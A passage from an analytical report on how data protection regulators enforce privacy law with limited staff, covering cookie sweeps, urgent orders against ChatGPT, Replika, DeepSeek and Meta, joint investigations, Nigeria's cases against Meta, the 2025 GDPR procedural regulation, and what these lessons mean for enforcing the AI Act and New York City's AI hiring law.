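Wrongly accusing firms damages the regulator. Utz and colleagues hand-checked a sample of sites that their program had flagged for setting cookies before consent, and 6.8% were false alarms. At that rate, a regulator sending 585 letters would wrongly accuse about 40 firms. A person should therefore check each result before the letter goes out, which limits how far a regulator can automate a sweep.

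Relapse depends on whether the firm gains from the breach. Seven months after the German experiment, only 3.5% of the repaired sites had the fault again, but their owners had nothing to gain from restoring it. Advertising cookies earn money, and a website can start setting them again whenever its marketing staff install a new tool. The ICO has promised to keep testing the top 1,000 sites. A regulator with less money could check a random sample of 100 repaired sites, which is enough to distinguish a relapse rate of about 4% from one of 20%.

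Firms must also believe that enforcement will follow the letter. The ICO could point to a recent example, its 2024 action against the gambling company Sky Betting and Gaming over cookies, which followed an investigation of nearly two years. The French orders followed large fines on Google and Amazon. By contrast, companies that waited for a ruling on noyb's complaints could reasonably expect it to take years.

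The more firms ignore the letter, the fewer a small team has time to write to. The ten-person team in the earlier example could write to 228 firms if one in ten ignored the letter and was then fined. If only one in 25 ignored it, about the share of failing British sites that still had not complied in December 2025, the team could write to 400. If firms stopped believing in the fines and half of them ignored the letter, it could write to only 59.

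## Orders to suspend or stop an AI system

An urgent order to stop using personal data takes effect while the regulator is still investigating, so a firm can't wait to see whether the regulator follows up, as it can with a warning letter. If an AI service depends on that data, the firm usually has to shut the service down in the regulator's country until it satisfies the regulator.

### How an urgent order works

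Data protection authorities (DPAs) issue urgent orders under Article 58 of the GDPR, which lets them limit or ban a use of data. Any national DPA can use this power against a firm that has no main establishment in the EU. If the firm has a lead authority, another DPA must rely on Article 66, which allows provisional measures on its own territory for up to three months when people's rights need urgent protection. Norway's DPA used Article 66 to ban Meta's personalised advertising in 2023.

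A DPA needs less evidence to order a firm to suspend or stop an AI system than to fine it. The DPA must identify a probable breach and a reason not to wait, but it need not prove that the firm was at fault or justify the amount of a fine. In its order against ChatGPT, Italy's DPA, the Garante, cited press reports and one check of its own, according to the translation in Diffchecker's *Provvedimento del 30 marzo 2023*.

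The Garante's president may sign an urgent order alone if its board cannot meet in time, but the order lapses unless the board ratifies it within 30 days. A firm that ignores the order risks a fine, and the people responsible risk three months to two years in prison, according to the notes to Sakimura's annotated translation.

A firm gains from delay when it contests a fine, but it loses money while it contests an order already in force, so the regulator's staff can take their time over the order. Suppose a firm earns €1 million a month in a country, and the changes the regulator wants would cost €5 million. An order suspending the service would cost the firm €1 million a month, so the changes would pay for themselves in five months.

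An order to suspend or stop an AI system works only if the courts leave it in force. Irish courts suspended the order on TikTok's data transfers during the appeal, and the company continued the transfers.

### ChatGPT in Italy

On 20 March 2023 some ChatGPT users reported seeing strangers' conversations in their chat windows. Ten days later the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, ordered a temporary limit on OpenAI's data processing. *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation of the processing* (Liguori and Foco, 2023) lists the order's four findings. The Garante found that OpenAI did not tell people how it used their data, had no proper legal basis for training on it, and gave inaccurate information about people. It also found that OpenAI did not check users' ages, although its terms excluded children under 13.

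OpenAI blocked access from Italy. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company would "of course defer" to the Italian government, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT reinstated in Italy but OpenAI still under review* (2023). OpenAI emailed the Garante on 3 April, and its top managers met the regulator's board by video two days later. By 7 April, the company had asked the Garante to lift the order.

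The Garante replied on 11 April with nine conditions, set out in Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023). OpenAI had to meet seven of them by 30 April to get the service back:

- publish a notice explaining how it used people's data for training, including the data of people who had never used ChatGPT;
- give those people a way to object;
- let people correct false information about themselves, or delete it if correction was technically impossible;
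- show users the notice before they signed up or logged in again;
- stop relying on a contract as the legal basis for training on users' data, and choose consent or legitimate interest instead;
- let users refuse such training if it chose legitimate interest;
- ask all users in Italy for their age and turn away those who said they were under 18.

The other two had later deadlines. OpenAI had to run an information campaign in the Italian media by 15 May. It also had to propose a real age verification system by 31 May and start introducing it by the end of September.

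ChatGPT returned to Italy on 28 April, 29 days after the order (ANSA, *ChatGPT available in Italy again*, 2023). OpenAI offered its new opt-out form to all European users, although the Garante had demanded such tools only for people in Italy. The campaign and the age verification system were still outstanding, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy's Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT*.

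Anyone could check OpenAI's compliance with most of the Garante's seven conditions by opening the website, as with the refusal button that the CNIL had ordered Google to add. The condition on legal basis was weaker, since OpenAI, like Meta, could meet it by changing only its legal argument. The Garante also did not order OpenAI to change its existing model.

Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) argues that OpenAI made these changes because a regulator forced it to. The timing strongly supports this for the notice, the opt-out and the age question. The article also argues that pressure from European regulators led OpenAI to set up a European base. That is less certain, because OpenAI created its Irish subsidiary on 24 March 2023, six days before the order.

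### What happened to the €15 million fine

The Garante continued its investigation and adopted a final decision in November 2024, 19 months after the order. Garante Privacy (2024) announced on 20 December that it had fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month information campaign on radio, television, newspapers and the internet. The Garante found that OpenAI had trained its models without first identifying a legal basis, did not inform people properly, lacked age checks and failed to report the March 2023 data breach to the regulator. OpenAI had also not run the information campaign due in May 2023.

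OpenAI appealed, which automatically stopped the campaign. In March 2025 a judge in Rome suspended the fine on condition that OpenAI provide a bank or insurance guarantee for the full amount. This condition reduces the benefit of appealing, because the firm has to pay for the guarantee and the regulator can be sure of collecting if it wins.

On 18 March 2026, the Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the whole decision because the Garante no longer had the power to make it. The Irish DPA had recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as its EU establishment on 15 February 2024, 20 days after the Garante opened formal proceedings. According to the court, the Garante should then have passed the case to the Irish DPA, the new lead authority.

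The Garante had argued that it could still punish breaches that had ended before February 2024, because the one-stop shop covered only continuing ones. The court relied on a 2019 opinion of the European Data Protection Board, under which any pending proceeding moves to the new lead authority. The court added that the power to decide a case should not depend on first settling a disputed question about the breach. It also noted that other DPAs had sent their OpenAI files to Ireland.

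The court did not decide whether OpenAI had broken the law. The law firm ADVANT Nctm expects the Irish DPA to take up the same allegations (*Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order*, 2026). *Establish, Then Escape?*, a critique of the judgment, doubts that it can, since OpenAI had no Irish establishment when it launched ChatGPT. If it can't, no regulator could punish the alleged breaches, and a firm under investigation in several countries could avoid every pending fine by opening an office in another.

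The critique identifies a real gap, but the court could rely on the Board's opinion, which makes no exception for breaches that have ended. The EU's top court would have to settle the question. In June 2026 ADVANT Nctm described the Italian part of the case as closed "for now".

The judgment does not affect urgent orders. It lists provisional measures under Article 66 as an exception to the lead authority's control, and OpenAI had not asked the court to annul the order of March 2023. The Garante can also still fine firms with no establishment in the EU. In July 2026 it fined the American company behind the chatbot Character.AI €158,000, partly for appointing its EU representative too late, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *AI*.

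Other DPAs have achieved less through ordinary procedures. Spain, Poland, France and several German states opened investigations into ChatGPT in 2023. By March 2026, none had published a final decision covering the period of ChatGPT's launch, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum.

The difference in staff time is probably just as large. Suppose an urgent order takes the ten-person team from the earlier example 60 staff days, including talks and a check that the firm has met the conditions. The team's 800 staff days would cover 13 such orders. If the team follows each order with a full investigation, as the Garante did, and each investigation takes 500 staff days, it can finish only one.

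### Replika and DeepSeek

The Garante had tried this method eight weeks before the ChatGPT order. On 2 February 2023 it ordered Luka, the American company behind the companion chatbot Replika, to stop using the data of people in Italy. The Garante was worried about children and emotionally fragile people and found that the app did not check ages. It suspended the order in June, subject to conditions.

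In 2025, two years after the order, the Garante fined Luka €5 million and found that the age checks the company had introduced in response were still deficient. A regulator that lifts an order because a company has promised changes has to test the result later, as it does with an undertaking.

The two companies that operate DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, had no office in Europe. On 28 January 2025 the Garante gave them 20 days to explain what data they collected and whether they stored it in China (Garante Privacy's *AI* (2025)). They replied within two days that they did not operate in Italy and that EU law did not apply to them. The Garante called this reply completely insufficient and banned them from using Italian users' data the same day (Garante Privacy's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025)).

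The DeepSeek app was already unavailable in Apple's and Google's Italian app stores on 29 January, the day before the ban, Pollina reported for Reuters in *DeepSeek blocked on Apple and Google app stores in Italy*. Italy's competition authority, AGCM, later described the removal as voluntary.

Italy's ban on DeepSeek achieved little. People who had already installed the app could still use it, and the website stayed open, according to Longo in *Deepseek, here's how the Privacy Guarantor wants to block it (for real)*. The ban stopped only new downloads, although the Cross-Border Data Forum describes DeepSeek as effectively excluded from the Italian market. As with Clearview AI, the regulator had nothing in Europe to seize. It could block users' access only through other companies, such as app stores and internet providers, and it would need a separate legal basis to compel them.

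### Brazil and Korea

In June 2024 Meta changed its privacy policy in Brazil so that it could train AI on people's public posts. On 2 July Brazil's DPA, the ANPD, ordered it to stop. The ANPD objected to Meta's legal basis, the lack of clear information, the difficulty of opting out and the use of children's data. It set a daily penalty of 50,000 reais, then about €8,000, which was trivial for Meta.

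Meta nevertheless stopped, and also switched off some of its generative AI features in Brazil. On 30 August the ANPD let training resume under a compliance plan. Meta agreed to notify users by email and in its apps, to simplify the objection form and to exclude under-18s' data until the ANPD reached a final decision. Since the penalty was so small, Meta probably complied because it wanted to launch AI products in one of its largest markets and expected harsher measures if it refused.

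DeepSeek suspended new downloads in South Korea from 15 February 2025 on the advice of the Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC), without a binding order. That month, the company also appointed a local agent and admitted that it had not paid enough attention to Korean law. Existing users kept their access, and the website stayed open, as in Italy.

In April the PIPC reported that DeepSeek had sent users' data, including the text they typed into the chatbot, to companies in China and the United States without consent. It recommended that DeepSeek delete the text it had passed to an affiliate of ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, and establish a lawful basis for any transfers abroad. It also asked for a privacy policy in Korean. Downloads resumed on 28 April.

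Within three weeks, DeepSeek rejected the Garante's authority and cooperated with the PIPC. The PIPC offered it a clear way back into the market, while the Garante's ban had no end date. But Korea may also have mattered more to DeepSeek commercially.

| Case | Date of measure | Time until the regulator lifted it or the service returned | What changed | Who lost access or gained protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
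| Replika, Italy | 2 February 2023 | More than four months | Age checks, still deficient in 2025 | Replika users in Italy |
| ChatGPT, Italy | 30 March 2023 | 29 days | Notices, opt-out, age question | All users in Italy, and Europeans who wanted to opt out |
| Meta, Brazil | 2 July 2024 | 59 days | Notices, simpler objection, no training on under-18s' data | Facebook and Instagram users in Brazil |
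| DeepSeek, Italy | 30 January 2025 | Ban still in place in March 2026 | App gone from stores, website still open | New users of the app |
| DeepSeek, Korea | 15 February 2025 | 72 days | Korean privacy policy, new terms for transfers abroad | New users of the app |

Each of these authorities has at most a few hundred staff, compared with about 1,000 at Britain's DPA. The ANPD had been operating for less than four years when it issued its order against Meta.

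### Ordering a firm to delete its model

A suspension ends when the firm changes its practice, but the firm can still benefit from the data through any model it has already trained. The American FTC has therefore ordered some firms to destroy their models too. In 2021 it settled with Everalbum, a photo storage company that had used customers' pictures to develop facial recognition for sale to businesses. Everalbum had to delete the photos of people who had closed their accounts, and any facial recognition models it had developed with customers' pictures. In 2022 the FTC imposed a similar duty on WW, formerly Weight Watchers, whose diet app Kurbo had collected data from children under 13 without their parents' permission. Its 2023 settlement with Rite Aid also required the deletion of models.

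Little is known about whether these firms complied. The FTC requires the firms to submit sworn reports but does not normally publish them, so the public has to trust the companies and the agency. Compliance would also be hard to check, because someone can copy a model file in minutes and a firm may already have used the old model to help train a new one.

AI companies replace their models often, so an order issued after a six-year investigation would destroy a product that the firm has probably already retired. These American cases also concerned specialised systems. A general-purpose model costs far more to replace, and most of its training data may be lawful, so a firm could argue strongly that deletion is disproportionate. European DPAs can in principle order the deletion of a model if lesser measures are not enough, as the European Data Protection Board accepted in its December 2024 opinion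 on AI models.

### Was the evidence too thin?

On the day the Garante announced its order, the Belgian lawyer Wery (2023) wrote in *ChatGPT interdit en Italie* that the order was rushed and poorly reasoned, and that it overlooked the fundamental questions about AI and the GDPR. On an Italian mailing list, Antonio (2023) pointed out that the order did not explain why the matter was urgent. The Garante mentioned the data breach in its press release but not in the order itself.

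These criticisms of the order's text are fair. A few sentences on the breach and the risk to children would have taken an hour to write, and would have protected the order if OpenAI had challenged it in court. But the Garante's full investigation later confirmed three of its four original findings. The Garante did not fine OpenAI for the fourth, on inaccurate information. The Cross-Border Data Forum questioned whether the fine was proportionate but thought the underlying breaches were difficult to dispute.

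A temporary order is also easier to correct than a fine if the regulator turns out to be wrong. A mistaken order still harms the firm and its users for a few weeks, so the regulator has good reason to set a short time limit and review the order early. The Garante reconsidered its order within 12 days.

### What users lose, and how they get round a block

Several groups of economists used the Italian ban as a natural experiment, because it cut off one country and left its neighbours alone. Their results on programmers disagree:

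- *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) found that the output of Italian programmers on GitHub, a site for sharing code, fell by about half for two working days and then recovered.
- *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) found effects that differed by experience. Less experienced programmers briefly produced more and better code without ChatGPT, while experienced ones did worse on routine tasks.
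- *Beyond Code* (2025) estimated an immediate fall in productivity of 8.7%.

The loss was probably real but small and brief, at least in 2023, when few firms had built ChatGPT into their work. A block on a leading AI service today would disrupt far more people, so a regulator should expect more resistance and more pressure from employers.

Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023) found in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* that shares in the Italian firms most exposed to generative AI did about 9% worse during Italy's ChatGPT ban than those of less exposed firms. Losing one chatbot for four weeks is very unlikely to explain so large a gap. Investors may have feared a long ban or stricter rules in general, in which case uncertainty caused most of the loss. A regulator can reduce that uncertainty by publishing early what the suspended firm must do to return, as the Garante did on 11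 April.

Some Italians got round the block on ChatGPT. *Beyond Code* reports that searches for VPNs, which hide a user's location, rose sharply and fell back once ChatGPT returned. Use of Tor, a network that conceals where traffic comes from, also rose. But many employers forbid such tools on work devices, as *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* notes. Evasion matters less if the regulator's aim is to make the firm change its service. OpenAI still had to meet the conditions to get its ordinary Italian users back. Evasion matters more against a firm like DeepSeek that has no intention of changing, because the block is then the only protection people get.

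### Would firms leave a small country?

Italy, Brazil and Korea are large markets. If the firm in the earlier calculation earned €50,000 a month in the country instead of €1 million, it would need more than eight years to recover the cost of its changes and would do better to leave. Residents would lose the service, and the order would have changed nothing in other countries.

A firm has more reason to comply if it can use the same changes in several countries, as OpenAI did with its opt-out form. Two weeks after the Italian order, the European Data Protection Board set up a task force on ChatGPT, so OpenAI could expect similar demands from the rest of the EU. A small country's DPA is therefore in a stronger position if it asks for changes that other DPAs are likely to want too, and coordinates with them before issuing the order.

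## Using complainants, courts and other regulators

Coordinating with other DPAs can strengthen an urgent order and let a small authority share the work of an investigation. A campaign group can also supply the evidence, and a consumer agency can bring the case itself. The small authority pays for little of this work, but whoever does it usually chooses the target and sets the pace, so the authority gives up some control over its priorities.

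### Complaints from campaign groups

Ordinary complaints often grow out of a private dispute, whereas groups such as noyb look for a practice that affects many people. They act on behalf of one of those people and file a complaint that already contains the evidence and the legal argument. They also have lawyers who can go to court if the DPA does nothing.

A few such complaints have led to a large share of Europe's fines. noyb says its own cases led to €1.69 billion, or almost 40%, of the €4.29 billion in fines that EU DPAs imposed from 2018 to 2023. But two cases against Meta account for almost €1.6 billion of that, and without them noyb's share falls to between 3% and 4%. Meta has appealed in both cases, and noyb has an interest in a high figure. The share is also based on the value of fines, so it doesn't show how many major decisions began with a prepared complaint. At least one later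 decision, the CNIL's €325 million fine on Google in 2025, did begin with one.

If a well-prepared complaint cut a contested case from 500 days to 400, the ten-person team from the earlier example could cover two cases in its 800 days instead of one. But the campaign group would have picked both, and the team would have no days left for cases of its own.

Relying on complaints from campaign groups may be worthwhile for a data protection authority that has already stopped opening its own investigations, because these groups look for practices that the people affected cannot see. But a group that wants a precedent will tend to target a famous company rather than a local debt collector.

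### The joint inquiry into 23andMe

In 2023 a hacker broke into 18,222 accounts at 23andMe, an American company that sells DNA tests, by trying passwords stolen from other websites. Many customers shared information with their genetic relatives through the site, so the hacker could see data on almost 7 million people. About 320,000 of them were in Canada and 155,592 in Britain.

Canada's Privacy Commissioner opened a case in February 2024. In June the commissioner and Britain's ICO announced a joint investigation, under an existing memorandum of understanding between them. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Joint investigation into a data breach at 23andMe* (2025) describes how they divided the work:

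| Work | Who did it |
|---|---|
| Requests for information, interviews with staff, analysis of the breach | Both |
| Preliminary report with provisional findings | Both |
| Oral hearing, April 2025 | ICO |
| Final findings | Each under its own law |
| Fine of £2.31 million, June 2025 | ICO |

Canadian privacy law does not allow Canada's commissioner to impose a similar fine (CP24, 2025). The ICO announced its fine almost exactly a year after the joint investigation began and about 20 months after the company reported the breach.

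Sharing the file also gave the ICO information it lacked. In December 2023 23andMe told the Canadian office that the hacker had accessed raw DNA data and that the number of victims had risen. The company did not tell the ICO until June 2024, two weeks after the joint investigation was announced, and said the omission was unintentional.

John Edwards, then the Information Commissioner, said that pooling resources allowed the two regulators to hold global companies to account, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *ICO fines DNA testing company 23andMe £2.31 Million*. Even so, 23andMe withheld its forensic report on the attack and some internal logs, citing legal privilege, and answered other requests late.

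The result of the joint investigation came too late to change much at 23andMe. The company had made two-step login compulsory about a month after it discovered the attack, long before the investigation. Its bankruptcy filing in March 2025, ten weeks before the ICO fined it, made the fine harder to collect. The two offices wrote to the American official overseeing the bankruptcy to insist that any buyer of the DNA data would have to obey their laws.

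Neither office has published how much staff time it saved. For example, if each office needed 200 staff days to establish the facts and 100 to apply its own law, they would spend 600 days working separately. If they established the facts once and spent 40 days on coordination, they would need 440, or 220 each instead of 300. The saving would shrink if one office had to wait for the other, or if they disagreed about what to investigate.

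### Borrowed experts and inspectors

The authorities that most need help are often the newest or those in the smallest countries. FRA found that these DPAs generally had the least money, staff and technical resources, and that DPAs across the EU lacked investigatory tools and research capacity.

The European Data Protection Board keeps a pool of outside experts who can work on a DPA's technical cases. A DPA with two technical specialists may be able to open some cases only by borrowing a third. The Board has also published free software for auditing websites, and each year it chooses one topic that the participating DPAs examine together, using a common set of questions.

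A coordinated action saves each DPA from designing its own check and lets it compare its results with its neighbours'. But the Board's topic may not be the most pressing one in a particular country, and a small DPA that takes part has less time for other work. Borrowed experts also leave when the case ends, sometimes before the appeal.

Sector regulators can help with inspections, because many already visit the firms that a DPA wants to check. Suppose a labour inspectorate visits 2,000 employers a year and agrees to ask each one two questions about recruitment software. A DPA could train the inspectors in a few days and learn more than it could from a year of its own visits. The inspectorate would still choose which employers to visit, probably by their accident records.

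US states can enforce the federal children's online privacy law alongside the FTC. In August 2026 a group of states settled with Meta for $16.68 billion, according to *Meta reaches $16.68B settlement over social media harms to children* (John, 2026). That is more than three times Facebook's 2019 penalty, but the case also covered harms to children beyond the collection of their data.

### Nigeria: two agencies against Meta

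The Nigeria Data Protection Commission (NDPC) became an independent regulator under a law passed in 2023. By then the Federal Competition and Consumer Protection Commission (FCCPC), the country's consumer and competition agency, was already investigating Meta and WhatsApp, and the two agencies worked on the case together.

The joint investigation took 38 months, according to the FCCPC (2025). In July 2024 the FCCPC imposed a $220 million penalty for discriminatory and exploitative treatment of Nigerian consumers. Its decision explicitly linked data protection with competition, as ARTICLE 19's *Meta decision a vital step for competition and safeguarding rights* points out. In April 2025 a tribunal upheld the penalty and nearly all of the decision. It confirmed that the consumer agency could act on privacy and that Meta's privacy policy broke Nigerian law.

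The DPA thus helped secure a privacy ruling that another agency's lawyers had to defend, but it had no say over the penalty. In September 2026 Meta was negotiating an out-of-court settlement with the consumer agency, according to Africa Intelligence's *Meta seeks settlement with Abuja following $220m fine* (2026).

The NDPC also opened its own case in September 2023 into advertising and other uses of data on Meta's platforms. After 17 months it ordered Meta to get express consent for personalised advertising, to stop sending data abroad without approval and to pay $32.8 million. Meta sued. In March 2025 the judge refused to suspend the orders while the case continued, but the NDPC settled that October and set aside all the orders.

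The newspaper Premium Times obtained the agreement, and allAfrica carries its report as *Inside Nigeria's Deal to Write Off $32.8 Million Fine Against Meta* (2026). Meta admitted nothing, but promised its "best endeavours" to improve its data protection and agreed to pay the NDPC's lawyers. In place of the order on consent, Meta promised to rely on an appropriate legal basis, which the law already required. According to BusinessDay, the NDPC says that it reduced the penalty without cancelling it, and that Meta will pay the government an undisclosed sum.

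Under the settlement, Meta is also supporting a two-year training and public awareness programme, which the NDPC launched in June 2026 (allAfrica's *NDPC, Meta Launch 2-Year Data Protection Initiative After Regulatory Settlement*, 2026). The NDPC says this does not limit its powers, but it now runs a programme that depends on a company it supervises.

Nigeria's advertising regulator did worse against Facebook. In June 2026 a court struck down its 60 billion naira penalty because the regulator had exceeded its powers and denied the company a fair hearing, according to Business Hallmark's *Court voids ARCON's N60bn penalty against Facebook Nigeria*.

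| Who acted | What they imposed or sought | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer agency, with the DPA | $220 million | Upheld in April 2025, settlement talks in September 2026 |
| DPA alone | $32.8 million and detailed orders | Set aside by settlement, late 2025 |
| Advertising regulator | 60 billion naira | Struck down in June 2026 |
| Private claim in Lagos | Compliance and damages | $100,000, September 2026 |
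| Private claim in Delta State | $25 million | Dismissed, September 2026 |

The consumer agency's penalty lasted longer than the DPA's, but one pair of cases can't show that cooperation was the reason. The DPA's case never reached a judgment, so nobody knows whether its orders would have survived. A partner's priorities can also change. In July 2026 Nigeria's president told the consumer agency to investigate Meta, Google, X and AI platforms after a petition from media organisations (Suleiman, 2026, *Tinubu directs FCCPC to investigate Meta, Google, X, AI platforms*). That may leave the same investigators less time for privacy cases.

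### Claims for compensation

Private lawsuits can add to a regulator's sanction or produce a ruling that the regulator gave up. In September 2026, about a year after the NDPC dropped its order on consent, a Lagos judge held that Meta could not rely on a contract with its users to profile them for advertising. The European Data Protection Board had rejected the same argument in 2022. The judge ordered Meta to pay $100,000 and gave it eight weeks to comply, according to *Meta loses Nigerian privacy suit over behavioural ads, must pay $100,000* (Rijo, 2026).

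The award is only 0.3% of the fine that the NDPC gave up, but more than 60 million Nigerians use Meta's platforms and others could bring similar claims.

The claimant in Delta State lost because she could not show that Meta had violated her privacy or used her data unlawfully (Agbo, 2026, *Court dismisses $25 million privacy suit against Meta in Delta*). A regulator's finding is useful to people who sue afterwards because a regulator, unlike an individual, can inspect a company's systems.

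Under the GDPR, anyone harmed by a breach can claim compensation. Suppose a DPA fines a firm €40,000 over a breach that harmed 100,000 customers. If 5,000 of them join a collective claim and a court awards each €100, the firm's bill rises from €40,000 to €540,000, and the claim takes almost none of the DPA's time.

The prospect of follow-on claims also gives the firm a much stronger reason to fight the finding. If an appeal costs €10,000 and only a €40,000 fine is at stake, appealing is worthwhile if the firm has more than a 25% chance of winning. If follow-on claims raise the amount at stake to €540,000, a 2% chance is enough. A DPA that expects such claims should therefore expect more appeals, even against small fines. It may also find firms more willing to settle, as long as the settlement contains no finding that claimants could use.

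### Waiting for the lead authority

The GDPR requires DPAs to cooperate in cross-border cases, where the other DPAs depend on the lead authority to investigate. This arrangement causes much of the delay in Europe's largest cases. The DPA that received the complaint has to answer to the complainant but can't decide the case.

In the dispute over Meta's use of a contract to justify personalised advertising, other DPAs objected that the Irish draft decision "reduces the GDPR to a pro forma instrument", as Zhou (2025) recounts in *From Data Processing to Artificial Intelligence*. The disagreement took up part of the four and a half years before the final decision, but without it the Irish DPA would have accepted Meta's argument. A small DPA with one good lawyer can therefore change the outcome of a case that it could not have investigated itself.

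The law firm Matheson attributes the system's failings to slow complaint handling and inconsistent national procedures. DPAs had no common rule on what a complaint must contain.

### The 2025 procedural regulation

In late 2025 the EU adopted a regulation *laying down additional procedural rules on the enforcement of Regulation (EU) 2016/679* (2025). It sets deadlines for cross-border cases:

| Step | Time limit |
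|---|---|
| The DPA that receives a complaint passes it to the likely lead authority | 6 weeks |
| That authority confirms its role, or asks the Board to settle a dispute about it | 6 weeks |
| The lead authority sends the other DPAs a summary of the key issues | 3 months after confirming |
| The lead authority submits a draft decision | 15 months after confirming, or 12 in simple cases |
| Extension for complex cases | Once, by up to 12 months |

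The regulation also requires DPAs to settle some disagreements earlier. If they cannot agree on what a complaint-based investigation should cover, the lead authority must ask the Board for an urgent binding decision before continuing. Other DPAs can then reopen that question only in limited circumstances. A DPA can close a complaint early if it has evidence that the breach has ended and the complainant does not object within four weeks. It can still investigate the same practice, which addresses part of the criticism of Ireland's settlements.

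A decision issued after the deadline is still valid, but a complainant can cite the missed deadline when asking a court to rule that the DPA failed to handle the complaint. If the lead authority extends its deadline and then misses it, another DPA that had warned of a need to act can take provisional measures in its own country without proving urgency. This lets a small DPA act when a case stalls, if it has the staff.

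The regulation came into force on 1 January 2026, according to McCann FitzGerald's *New Regulation to Streamline Cross-Border GDPR Enforcement*. Its deadlines apply only to complaints lodged and investigations opened after 2 April 2027, so they do not cover the Irish inquiries into X that began in 2025 and 2026. The draft decision on a complaint lodged on 3 April 2027 would be due by about the end of September 2028, or a year later with the extension. By comparison, The Irish Times reported that the Irish DPA sent Meta a draft decision in October 2025 on a complaint one person had made in 2018, in a case separate from the contract dispute.

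The deadlines do not apply to purely domestic cases or to the courts, where disputes over the largest Irish fines have lasted years. A DPA with a fixed number of staff will probably meet the deadlines by moving people from domestic work to cross-border complaints, many of which campaign groups write. From 2027, these groups will therefore have more influence over what a lead authority works on, although they must prove that they are acting for a real person.

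## How far the record carries over to AI rules

DPAs got their quickest results on breaches an inspector could see. The CNIL needed only a browser to show that Google made cookies harder to refuse than to accept, while the argument over Meta's legal basis for advertising lasted more than seven years. The AI Act also mixes duties that are easy to check with others that are very hard to check, so data protection strategies suit some of them far better than others.

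### Sorting the AI Act's duties

| How a regulator can check | Duties under the AI Act | Similar duties in data protection | What worked there |
|---|---|---|---|
| From outside, with a browser or a test account | Telling users they face a chatbot, labelling generated content, publishing a training-data summary, registering high-risk systems | Cookie banners, privacy notices | Sweeps with letters, and sanctions for firms that ignore them |
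| From documents | Technical files, risk management, copyright policies, developers' safety frameworks | Risk assessments, records of how a firm uses data | Audits, dated undertakings and talks before launch, with mixed results |
| With access to the system and specialists | Evaluating a general-purpose model, testing a high-risk system for bias | Almost none | No proven strategy |

An inspector can check within minutes whether a chatbot tells users that they are talking to a machine. A sweep of several hundred chatbots would look much like the British sweep of websites. Deepfakes need a different test, because someone who finds an unlabelled video often can't tell whether AI made it, or which tool did. A regulator would do better to sign up for the popular video generators, make a few clips with each and look for the label.

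Some outside checks can only partly show whether a company has complied. Developers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training data, and the Commission has given them a template, according to *Commission presents template for General-Purpose AI model providers* (2025), a notice from Malta's DPA, the IDPC. Anyone can see whether a developer has filled in the template, but only someone with access to the data can tell whether the answers are true. Similarly, if a company is missing from the register, it may have broken the law or may simply have no high-risk system.

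A regulator can learn more from documents, though mostly about what a firm intended. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, for example, requires developers of the riskiest models to assign responsibility for risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), developers must describe this division in their written safety frameworks. A lawyer can check this by reading the framework. The same commitment requires developers to give the people responsible adequate money, staff and computing power, which a regulator needs records and interviews to verify. It also requires a "healthy risk culture", which is hard to prove from documents. The British audits of recruitment tools found real faults from this kind of evidence, but PwC's assessment of Facebook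 missed a serious one.

The hardest duties fall on developers whose models pose systemic risks. According to the European Commission, they must evaluate those models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from attack. To check an evaluation properly, a regulator has to run the model itself, using testers who know how to draw out dangerous behaviour. No DPA has had to do this routinely, and most have few technical experts of any kind.

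The closest precedent for relying on outside expertise is the European Data Protection Board's pool of experts. The AI Office is taking a similar approach with a network of evaluators and a tender for technical help, part of which covers the safety of AI agents. Outside evaluators may also work for the developers they test, so the Commission has been discussing how independent they must be.

### New York City's hiring law

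New York City began enforcing a law on AI in recruitment in July 2023, more than four years before the AI Act's rules on the subject apply. Local Law 144 covers software that scores, ranks or classifies job applicants. An employer that uses such a tool must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year, publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool. Breaches carry penalties of $500 to $1,500 a day.

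The city gave the job to its Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (2025), the commissioner told the city council that the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the law. The department held roundtables, published answers to common questions and took what Mayuga called an "education-first approach", but otherwise mostly waited for complaints.

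New York City's enforcement agency received two complaints in the first two years of the city's law on automated hiring tools, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). Ireland's DPA received more than 16,000 new cases in 2025, but most of the people who complained could see what had gone wrong. A rejected job applicant rarely knows that software ranked the applications.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students checked the websites of 391 employers and found only 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers had not necessarily broken the law, because it covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule human judgement. One employer may therefore need an audit while another using the same software does not. Outsiders cannot see how much weight a recruiter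 gives a score, so they cannot count the firms that break the law.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) and Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, report its main findings:

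- The department had reviewed the published bias audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems.
- Three quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer.
- The department had mostly not used its own investigation procedures, or the technical advice available from the city's technology office.

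The 17 problems are potential breaches, because nobody has fully investigated them. But the 32 companies were among the few that had published an audit, so the department missed these problems in the group that was easiest to check. It had also taken its list of companies from researchers at Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union.

The department accepted ten of the auditors' 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to study why so few people complained or to set up a process for finding breaches without a complaint. It cited limited resources and said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. The lack of evidence is a weak argument, because a regulator that waits for complaints, and whose hotline loses most of them, would see no such evidence even if non-compliance were widespread.

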